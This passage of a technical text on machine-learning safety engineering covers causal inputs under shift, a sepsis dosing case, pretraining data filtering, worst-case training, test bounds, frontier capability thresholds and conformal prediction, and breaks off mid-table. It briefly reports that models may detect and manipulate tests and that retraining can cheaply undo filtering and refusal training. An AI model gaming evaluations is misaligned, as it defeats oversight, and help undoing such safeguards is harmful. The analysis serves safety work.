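Even when all the assumptions hold, the theory promises less than it may seem to. Let $f_\theta$ be a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $Q$ range over every distribution that could result from changing the inputs without touching the equation for the outcome. The model that uses the true causal relation is the one that solves

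$$\min_\theta \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_Q[L(f_\theta(X), Y)].$$

The rule based on smoking has the smallest error in the worst case. If a hospital used its portable machine only for healthy patients, the machine rule's accuracy would fall to zero, while the smoking rule would still be 80 percent accurate. But most hospitals don't use their portable machines this way.

### The evidence against using only causes

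In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data for each task came from several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

The inputs were sorted using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. An input counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the input. A wider "arguably causal" set added the doubtful cases. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 inputs were causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. The arguably causal set had 17, including obesity and diet. Another six, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes.

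Nastl and Hardt trained 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models given all inputs were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of statistical error. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal inputs did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. Accuracy also fell significantly less from the old domain to the new with all inputs than with causal inputs in seven tasks. The reverse was true only for deaths in hospital, because the causal models again predicted the most common answer.

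Adding the outcome's effects to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where the researchers could try it. Invariant risk minimisation and similar methods never beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks.

Some of this reflects how little information the causal models had. In two intensive-care tasks they received 5 of 7,491 inputs. But the arguably causal sets had 1,445 inputs in those tasks and did not beat the full sets either. A more serious limitation for safety is that the study measured accuracy, which can hide a rare and dangerous rule. Nastl and Hardt mention the pneumonia data as a case where causal methods might prove useful. They say their results contradict the belief that the theory's assumptions hold in ordinary data sets, not the theory itself, and they put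 the burden of proof on its supporters.

### When leaving out an input helps

In reply to Nastl and Hardt, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. Many of the inputs that Nastl and Hardt had called causal were the ones whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, including place of birth and race in the income prediction task. For many of the non-causal inputs, that relation hardly changed. Either the inputs had been wrongly labelled as causal or non-causal, or unrecorded factors were interfering, so Nastl and Hardt's study had not tested stable causes against unstable correlations.

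They then simulated data in which the relation between the non-causal inputs and the outcome either stayed the same or reversed. The model with all inputs performed better when the relation stayed the same, and the causal model performed better when it reversed. This supports the theory but does not help a developer much. Nastl and Hardt had consulted the research literature and still ended up with unstable inputs, and a hospital's developers would probably do no better.

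In the two-hospital example, suppose a new hospital uses the portable machine for a share $s$ of its ill patients and a share $1-s$ of the others. The model with both inputs then has an accuracy of $s$, and the model with smoking alone still has 80 percent. Leaving out the machine therefore improves accuracy only if $s$ is below 0.8. If $s$ drifts from 0.90 to 0.85, the model with smoking alone is still less accurate. A model restricted to recorded causes is also less accurate in every setting if those causes are weak predictors and the other inputs are stable, which seems to describe many of the 16 tasks.

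A small number of labelled cases from the new setting can settle the matter. Kostin and colleagues analyse a procedure for linear models that trains one candidate for each plausible set of inputs on the plentiful old data, then uses the new cases to choose or combine them. If $\Delta$ is the gap in expected loss between the best candidate and the others, and there are $k$ candidates, the number of new cases needed grows roughly as

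$$\frac{\log k}{\Delta}.$$

Causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large, because large shifts tend to produce large gaps. When the gaps are smaller, no procedure can reliably exploit that knowledge. Even a cruder method, counting each model's mistakes on about 20 patients from hospital B, would usually show that the smoking model is better. If $s$ were 0.82, it would take about 3,000 patients to tell the models apart, but the choice between them would hardly matter.

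Other recent results are mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports high accuracy for a model that uses only direct causes, including on patients admitted after those in its training data. *When Shift Happens* (2025) found that no method was best across all the causal structures it simulated. *CAFE* (2026) describes a compromise in which an approximate causal diagram guides a program's construction of new inputs without excluding other inputs. When the researchers changed the inputs but kept the causal relations fixed, a test that favours causal methods, its accuracy fell a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest competing methods. On US census data, where the researchers did not control the shift, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance across states and years.

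The evidence is against dropping every input that is not a cause. The case for dropping an input is much stronger when a developer can name the mechanism that will change, such as a hospital's rules for using a scanner or the contracts behind IBM's resignation data. Finding such mechanisms is part of hazard analysis, and removing an input is not always the right response to them.

### A dosing policy redesigned around a hazard

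Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat severe cases with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree on the best doses. Jia (2021), in *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, started from a published model that recommends doses by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. The data came from past intensive-care patients. Every four hours the policy set the fluid and vasopressor doses, each at one of five levels. The reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not, with smaller intermediate rewards for signs of improvement.

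Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers first mapped how hospital staff would use the recommendations. They then asked what could go wrong at each step, using prompts such as "omission", "incorrect" and "late", and identified six hazards for the vasopressor. Jia concentrated on a sudden change of dose, which can cause dangerously low blood pressure or a stroke. The team listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked tube and a doctor who trusts the software too much. Five concerned the design of the model, and each became a requirement. One requirement was that the model must have the inputs it needs to control sudden changes.

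Jia then checked the policy against records of 2,160 patients and found that it often jumped between no vasopressor and the highest level in a single step. The redesign gave the model one new input, the change from the previous dose, and added a penalty to its training objective:

$$\lambda \max(|V| - 0.75,\; 0).$$

Here $V$ is the recommended dose minus the previous one, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A change of 0.27 incurs no penalty, but a jump from zero to 0.786, the middle of the highest range, does.

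| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | 60 (3%) | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 10.9 |
| Redesigned model | 170 (8%) | 8.07 |

A developer who looked only at the reward would have chosen the original model. The redesign lost most of the model's estimated advantage over the doctors, but it reduced the number of patients with a large jump by 78 percent. The reward figures are less certain than the counts because Jia estimated them with a simulation fitted to past records rather than a clinical trial.

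The redesign reduced the hazard without removing it. A hard limit on the size of each change would have prevented the model from recommending large changes, but doctors made such changes for 3 percent of patients and may sometimes have had good reason. The threshold for a large change is also somewhat arbitrary. Moving from the middle of the lowest non-zero range to the middle of the highest is a change of 0.746, just below the threshold.

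The top claim of Jia's safety case is that the risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is "controlled". The part of the argument about sudden dose changes relies on several barriers, some of them outside the model. For example, the infusion pump has an alarm, and a doctor records a recommendation before seeing the software's and then makes the final decision. For the model itself, the counts of large dose changes support the requirement that such changes be "close to clinician practice", and the new input and the penalty support the more detailed requirements under it.

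A reviewer could raise two objections to this part of the case. First, the requirement gives no number for "close", so it is unclear whether the policy's 8 percent is close enough to the doctors' 3 percent. Second, the case cites a ranking of the inputs that mattered most, which Jia obtained by training a second model to imitate the policy. That model predicted only whether the policy would recommend a vasopressor, not how much, so the ranking provides no evidence about sudden changes in dose.

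### Removing knowledge from a language model

Developers can apply the same principle to what a language model knows by removing dangerous text before training. Instead, they usually train the model on a huge amount of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests, which resembles keeping the hydrogen and adding equipment to prevent sparks. Refusal training is a weak control for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because a little further training can undo it.

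O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed about 8 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9 percent from the final stage. They tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

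Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or parts of words), using medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but none in other subjects. On medical text, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about one 30th for document filtering.

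The hazard can return because the removed knowledge still exists elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the models used it well. Adding a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the passage.

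Data filtering is harder to undo by retraining alone than the usual trained refusals are. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on biological-threat text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Even so, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing this safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text and the skill to use it.

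Results were similar for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size, but even in the largest model, training on the missing proteins restored the ability for about $80. The loss was also uneven. A single family of viruses accounted for most of it and some others showed almost none, so a safety case that cited only the average would overstate what the filter had removed.

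Developers can make it harder for a model to relearn knowledge that was filtered out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training steps that push the model away from the unwanted knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, a one-billion-parameter model then needed over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. This makes retraining harder but doesn't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt. Anyone who claims that filtering has removed a hazard therefore has to specify what the model can read in use and who can retrain it.

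## Safety reserves in training and acceptance tests

Dropping an input or filtering training data works only if developers know what to remove. A safety reserve requires less knowledge because the same margin can absorb several kinds of error. Developers can build a reserve into training, by choosing a model partly for its results in bad conditions, or into the acceptance test that the finished model must pass.

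### Ratios and differences

Varshney and Alemzadeh write $\theta$ for what developers do not know about the conditions of use, such as how common a disease will be or which patients a small clinic will see. Let $R(h,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $h$ in conditions $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ the loss of the best model that someone who knew $\theta$ could have chosen. The counterpart of a safety factor is to choose the model that solves

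$$\min_h \max_\theta \frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)},$$

and the counterpart of a safety margin is to solve

$$\min_h \max_\theta \,\bigl(R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\bigr).$$

Suppose an X-ray model will operate in normal conditions 95 percent of the time and in shifted conditions, such as images from an unfamiliar scanner, the other 5 percent.

| | Error, normal | Error, shifted | Average error | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
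|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 6% | 2.20% | 1 | 0 points |
| Model A | 2% | 15% | 2.65% | 2.5 | 9 points |
| Model B | 3% | 8% | 3.25% | 1.5 | 2 points |

The average favours A, but both worst-case rules favour B. The price of B's reserve is one extra mistake in every 100 normal cases.

Whether to accept B's higher average error depends on how much the developers trust the 5 percent figure. If a share $p$ of cases is shifted, A's average error is $2 + 13p$ percent and B's is $3 + 5p$ percent, which are equal when $p$ is one eighth. A developer who is sure that $p$ is near 5 percent, and who considers all mistakes equally bad, should choose A. One who thinks it could be 15 percent has good reason to choose B. The worst-case rules ignore $p$, so they are useful when nobody knows it, but they waste information if a reliable estimate is available.

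Comparing each model with the best achievable one prevents a condition in which every model does badly from determining the choice. Suppose the model will also be used on badly blurred images, where the best possible error is 40 percent, A's is 40 and B's is 41. A rule based only on the largest error would choose A because it is one point better on blurred images, even though B is seven points better on the unfamiliar scanner. The ratio and the difference still favour B.

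The two rules can favor different models. A model C with errors of 3.6 and 7 percent has a worst ratio of 1.8 and a worst difference of 1.6 points, so it beats B on the difference but loses on the ratio. The difference counts extra mistakes, so it is the better guide when every mistake does similar harm. The ratio can give too much weight to conditions where mistakes are very rare, since an error of 0.01 percent counts as ten times as bad as one of 0.001 percent.

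The analogy with bridges is loose because a bridge's safety factor measures spare strength, while these formulas measure how far a model falls short of the best one. A model with a ratio of 1 can still have an error of 6 percent, which may be far too high for clinical use. Developers also need labelled cases from the shifted conditions to estimate $R^*$, and they may have none.

*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* defines the safety margin more simply, as the difference between a model's performance on its training set and its performance in the open world. This difference is easier to measure but is a poor target on its own. A model that is wrong 30 percent of the time everywhere shows no difference, even though its error rate in normal conditions is 28 points higher than that of the best achievable model.

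### Choosing the conditions to guard against

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of training methods built on the same idea. Developers choose a set $\mathcal{U}$ of probability distributions that the model should withstand and train for the worst of them:

$$\min_h \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[L(h(X),Y)].$$

A common choice for $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all distributions within some distance $\rho$ of the training data. Developers have to choose $\rho$, which acts as the safety factor.

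Suppose a model makes 30 mistakes on 1,000 X-rays, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every reweighting that makes no X-ray more than ten times as common as before. The worst reweighting puts all the weight on 100 X-rays, including the 30 mistakes, so the worst-case error is 30 percent instead of 3 percent. If the limit is fifty times, the worst reweighting puts all the weight on 20 of the mistakes, and the error is 100 percent. With $\mathcal{U}$ this large, a model with 20 mistakes has the same worst-case error as one with 300.

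Even the smaller set achieves little here. When the loss just counts mistakes, the worst-case error depends only on how many mistakes the model makes, so this form of DRO selects the same model as ordinary training. It can select a different model when the loss grades mistakes by severity. But reweighting cannot add a kind of X-ray that the training set lacks. Some versions of DRO let the images change slightly, which protects against noise but not against a new disease.

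Developers can get more from the method if they know which cases might become more common together. In group DRO they divide the training data into groups, for example by hospital, and minimise the loss of the worst one:

$$\min_h \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}[L(h(X),Y) \mid \text{group } g].$$

This covers every mixture of the groups, because the average loss of a mixture cannot exceed the loss of its worst member. The training program keeps a weight for each group. After each step it multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, then with $\eta = 1$ their next weights are about 0.35 and 0.65.

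This procedure can fail with large neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) reports that such networks fit nearly every training example, so the training loss is near zero for every group and gives no basis for weighting one group more than another. The networks still did badly on new examples from the rare groups. With an added limit on how closely the networks could fit the training data, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

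Results on naturally occurring shifts are less encouraging. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of data sets with such shifts. On one task, detecting toxic online comments, the groups depended on which demographic identities a comment mentioned, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56 to 70 percent. On another, finding tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, group DRO reached 68 percent accuracy and ordinary training reached 70, a difference well within the variation between runs.

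The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. The toxic-comment groups were all present in training, so the method could give them more weight, but it had no examples from the new hospital. For tabular data, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) found with their benchmark *TableShift* that robust methods could narrow the gap between old and new settings, but with lower accuracy in the old ones. Nastl and Hardt's comparison of causal and ordinary models supports a similar conclusion. Group DRO is a reasonable reserve against a change in the mix of known groups, but these results give little reason to rely on it in a hospital unlike any in the training data.

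### A cap on one group's share of the harm

Varshney and Alemzadeh describe "a different sort of safety factor" for fairness. It limits how much more harm a model may do to members of a protected group, defined for example by race or gender, than to everyone else. Per person, the condition is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{protected group}]}{\mathbb{E}[L \mid \text{others}]} \leq \frac{5}{4}.$$

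If the expected harm to others is 4 units per person, the expected harm to a member of the protected group may be at most 5.

The formula in their paper sums the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size, which makes a large difference when the protected group is small. Suppose the protected group makes up 10 percent of patients, and the model is wrong for 9 percent of them and 3 percent of other patients. The protected group's total is then only a third of the others' total, so the model passes even though each member of the group faces three times the risk. The rule's stated aim concerns the risk to members, so developers should divide each group's total by its size.

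The figure of 5/4 comes from inverting the four-fifths rule in US employment practice, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Capping the ratio of harm rates at 5/4 is not equivalent to that rule. If an employer hires 90 percent of one group and 72 percent of another, the ratio is exactly four fifths and the employer passes. But the rejection rates are 10 and 28 percent, a ratio of 2.8, so a developer who treats rejection as the harm would find the cap much stricter than the original rule.

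A model can also meet the cap by getting worse. If the error rate is 10 percent for the protected group and 5 percent for others, the ratio is 2. Raising the others' rate to 8 percent lowers the ratio to 1.25 without helping anyone. Developers who use the cap therefore also need an upper limit on each group's risk.

### What a test without failures proves

Safety engineers can also require a finished model to do better in testing than its use demands. Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each case and developers run $n$ independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is 5 percent when

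$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ tests without a failure. A model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such test runs.

Developers therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. With a reserve factor of two, they must show a rate below 1 in 20,000, which takes about 60,000 tests. If their plan allows for one failure and one occurs, the bound is about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 tests. Some critical subsystems have a limit of one in a billion, which would take three billion tests without a failure, or 95 years at one test a second.

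A model that fails once in 20,000 cases is twice as good as a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate of about 1 in 285,000. Developers whose model fails may be tempted to adjust it and try again, which undermines the bound. If they submit 14 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and run 30,000 fresh tests on each, the chance that at least one passes is about 51 percent. Reusing the old tests is worse, because the developers can fix the specific failures those tests revealed.

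The bound also fails if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 30,000 tests of a driving system are video frames, 100 from each of 300 drives, and frames from the same drive tend to succeed or fail together because they share weather and road. In the extreme case, the developers have only 300 independent tests and the upper bound is 1 in 100. That is 100 times the bound for 30,000 independent tests, so a reserve factor of two is far too small to compensate.

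Test conditions may also differ from those in use. If 5 percent of real cases come from conditions missing from the tests, passing every test places no limit on the failure rate in those cases. The true overall failure rate could be as high as 5 percent, 500 times the claimed limit. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* cites research showing that ImageNet's fixed test set represents the visual world too poorly to judge modern image classifiers reliably. It also cites evidence that careless data collection can make a data set's labels differ systematically from the real task. A model may then pass the test by repeating the labellers' mistakes.

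A factor of two covers some errors of known size. If graders miss half of all failures, the true failure rate is up to twice the calculated bound, which the reserve just covers. In an assurance case, developers should list each of these problems as a defeater and say which ones the reserve is large enough to cover. They can answer the others only with evidence about how they chose the tests.

### Margins below danger thresholds

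Failure-free testing is a poor fit for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Users can type anything, and some search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A model may also behave differently during testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Developers therefore also set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The safety margin is how far a model is below a threshold, and developers require stronger safeguards before the model reaches it.

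The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) is the most important official text on such margins. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. They expected the chapter's obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

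A company that signs the Code must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It must also take account of three sources of doubt:

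- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- Users may get around the safeguards.

These correspond fairly closely to the heavier loads, imperfect theory and weaker materials that a bridge's safety factor covers. If the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable with the margin included, it must not proceed. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

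The Code does not specify how large the margin must be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must set the criteria in advance so that they cannot relax them just before a release. This protection is weaker if a company can still decide at the last moment how far below a tier a model must be.

Developers' own policies are no more exact. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins". As an example, it says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound, because users may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities. Its safeguards for biology show a margin in practice. In June 2025, as its models approached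 the threshold it calls "high", OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests.

As an early warning, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability before its next full assessment. Google can adjust these thresholds if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. It can also update a threshold after a model reaches it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level. This may be right if the first threshold was too cautious, but the main protection is then the staff's judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

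According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the AI company xAI published numerical limits for risks from its models. For biological and chemical risks, the limit was answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For loss of control, it was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie. These limits are pass marks rather than safety margins, and a precise pass mark can still be too weak. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, someone who asked 20 of them would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attackers would also choose their wording to improve those odds.

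### The missing load test

Engineers can load a steel beam until it bends and compare its strength with the weight it will carry in the same units, but nobody can do this for a model's ability to help cause a catastrophe. Suppose a model scores 40 percent on a biology test and experts set the danger threshold at 60 percent. The margin is 20 points and the safety factor is 1.5, but the experts can't interpret either figure without knowing how test scores relate to danger, because the next five points might include the one skill that a would-be attacker lacks.

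Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in scale between its current models and a danger threshold. Computing power can be measured, but the company still had to predict what a larger model could do. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its record of policy changes that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not make confident predictions of this kind with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts, and it judged the resulting risk minimal.

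Anthropic dropped its figure for the size of the buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine one. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The July 2026 version has no rule about buffers and instead calls for strong arguments that the risk is low.

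A bridge's safety factor also covers things no load test measures, such as human error and unknown ways of failing, which is an argument for using margins in machine learning too. But bridge builders can correct a factor that is too small because they have a long record of which structures stood and which fell. Developers of general-purpose models have only a short record, and they cannot wait for catastrophes to provide more evidence.

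They can calibrate part of the margin more safely, for example by comparing each model's test score at release with the best score anyone obtained from it a year later. If later users had raised scores by up to half, a margin smaller than that would be hard to defend. This comparison would address one of the doubts in the Code, that the original tests missed some abilities, but it would not show where the danger threshold lies.

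When OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it assumes that the model has. This practice does not require a numerical margin, but it does require tests that can rule out a crossing, and these become harder to find as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is a precaution associated with the threshold.

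The sixfold buffer was easier to check than the wording that replaced it. Because the policy contained a number, Anthropic's own review could establish that its tests had fallen short. It would be much harder to show that a company had breached an "appropriate" margin. Developers therefore have a reason to publish a figure even if it is partly a convention, as long as they do not present it in an assurance case as evidence that the risk is low.

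## Safety margins around individual predictions

The safety reserves in training and testing are the same for every case. A fixed margin around an obstacle will be needlessly wide in clear daylight or dangerously narrow in fog. If a system can estimate how uncertain each prediction is, it can widen the margin only when necessary.

Suppose a driverless car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7.5 m/s². To stop, it needs

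$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7.5} = 7.5 + 15 = 22.5 \text{ metres}.$$

A car's model estimates that an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, and the car needs 22.5 metres to stop. With a margin of 5 metres, the obstacle could be as near as 25 metres. That leaves 2.5 metres to spare, so the car can wait about 0.17 seconds for another camera image before it has to brake. With a margin of 10 metres, the obstacle could be only 20 metres away, and the car should brake immediately. If the obstacle really is that near, the car will still hit it at about 6 m/s, so a wide margin is most useful when the car applies it early.

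### Noise and lack of knowledge

The car's distance estimate can be uncertain for two reasons. Rain may scatter the beam of its laser rangefinder, so that repeated measurements of the same obstacle differ, or the obstacle may be an overturned lorry, which was not in the model's training data. The lorry causes epistemic uncertainty, which more examples can reduce. *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) contrasts this with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, such as the scatter in the rain, and does not shrink with more examples.

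Many neural networks output a probability with each prediction, but *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* warns that this number does not fully represent the network's uncertainty and cannot guarantee that failures are predictable. A common way to estimate lack of knowledge is to train an ensemble, meaning several networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. They tend to agree on familiar inputs, where the training data left them little choice, and to differ on unfamiliar ones. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a distance $\mu_m$ with noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, the total variance is

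$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The left-hand sum estimates the noise, and the right-hand sum measures the disagreement.

Suppose four networks estimate the distance to a parked car as 26.5, 29.5, 30.5 and 33.5 metres, and the distance to an overturned lorry as 23, 29, 31 and 37 metres. The average is 30 metres in both cases, but the standard deviation is 2.5 metres for the car and 5 metres for the lorry. If the noise is negligible, the safety margin should be twice as large for the lorry.

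The ensemble does not determine how many standard deviations wide the margin should be. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) points out that ensembles need a lot of computation and that their estimates have no statistical guarantee. All four networks learned from the same data, so they could all predict the same wrong distance.

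### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction supplies the missing guarantee by checking the model against cases it has not seen. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which works with any model:

1. Train the model, and set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in the training.
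2. Compute the size of the model's error on each calibration case.
3. Choose an error target $\alpha$, such as 10 percent, and find the $k$-th smallest error, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error $\hat q$.
4. For each new case, report the interval from the prediction minus $\hat q$ to the prediction plus $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases and a 10 percent target, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the margin is the 90th smallest error.

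The proof relies on ranking the new case's unknown error together with the 99 calibration errors. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error, so the interval contains the true value. This argument does not require the model to be accurate or its errors to follow a bell curve, but a bad model has large errors and therefore gets wide intervals.

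To make the margin depend on the case, developers divide each error by an uncertainty score $u(x)$, such as the ensemble's standard deviation, before ranking. The interval for a new case with prediction $f(x)$ is then

$$f(x) \pm \hat q\, u(x).$$

If the 90th smallest ratio is 2, the parked car gets a margin of 5 metres and the lorry gets 10, as in the braking example. The guarantee still holds if the score is poor, but the wide margins end up in the wrong places.

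For braking, the only dangerous error is to overestimate the distance to an obstacle. Developers can therefore rank only the overestimates, so that the error target applies directly to them. Planners for moving robots use the same idea in two or three dimensions. The controller in *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges each detected obstacle until the real one lies inside with the chosen probability. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) calculates a separate enlargement for each future step of a robot's plan, because a moving obstacle may turn or change speed and the prediction error grows with time.

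A 10 percent error target is lax for a car. If errors are independent, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of ten obstacles lies outside its interval. A stricter target needs more data because $k$ cannot exceed $n$. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. With 9,999 cases, the margin is the largest error among them. *Can Conformal Prediction Obtain Meaningful Safety Guarantees for ML Models?* reports that the method, tested with leading image classifiers on ImageNet, failed to deliver the guarantees that safety-critical uses would require.

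### Averages over cases and calibration sets

The coverage of a set of intervals is the share that contain the true value. Split conformal prediction guarantees a target coverage only on average over all cases, so a group can have no coverage even when the average meets the target. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. If the intervals contain the true value for everyone in A and no one in B, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent. For a car, group B could be obstacles at night. No method can guarantee the target coverage for every possible input without further assumptions, but developers can calibrate separately for groups they have identified in advance if they have calibration cases for each group.

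The 90 percent is also an average over the calibration sets that developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases, the true coverage of a single system has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. It has a 46 percent chance of being below 90 percent and a 6 percent chance of being below 85 percent. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keeps coverage between 88 and 92 percent.

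*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the single system that developers will use when data are scarce. With 99 calibration cases, this would mean setting the margin at the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, so that the system has a 97 percent chance of covering at least 90 percent of new cases. A regulator who has to approve one car model would find this more useful than a guarantee that holds on average over possible calibration sets.

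### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The ranking argument fails if new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that conformal prediction mainly captures noise in the data and may lose its coverage under distribution shift. Scaling the margin by an ensemble's disagreement helps only if the disagreement grows as fast as the errors do.

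Some shifts make the margins too wide. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the new cases came more often from a region with little noise. Coverage rose from the intended 90 percent to 94.6 percent, and the intervals were 18 percent wider than necessary.

Shifts in the other direction can be drastic. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks in which a model chooses among fixed answers, such as payment terms. Here conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of an interval, and coverage is the share of sets that contain the right one. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on later ones. The target was 90 percent. Coverage stayed between 73 and 99.9 percent on five tasks and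 collapsed on the other three:

| Task | Possible answers | Coverage before the shift | Coverage after the shift | Gain from adaptive margins | Gain from retraining every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
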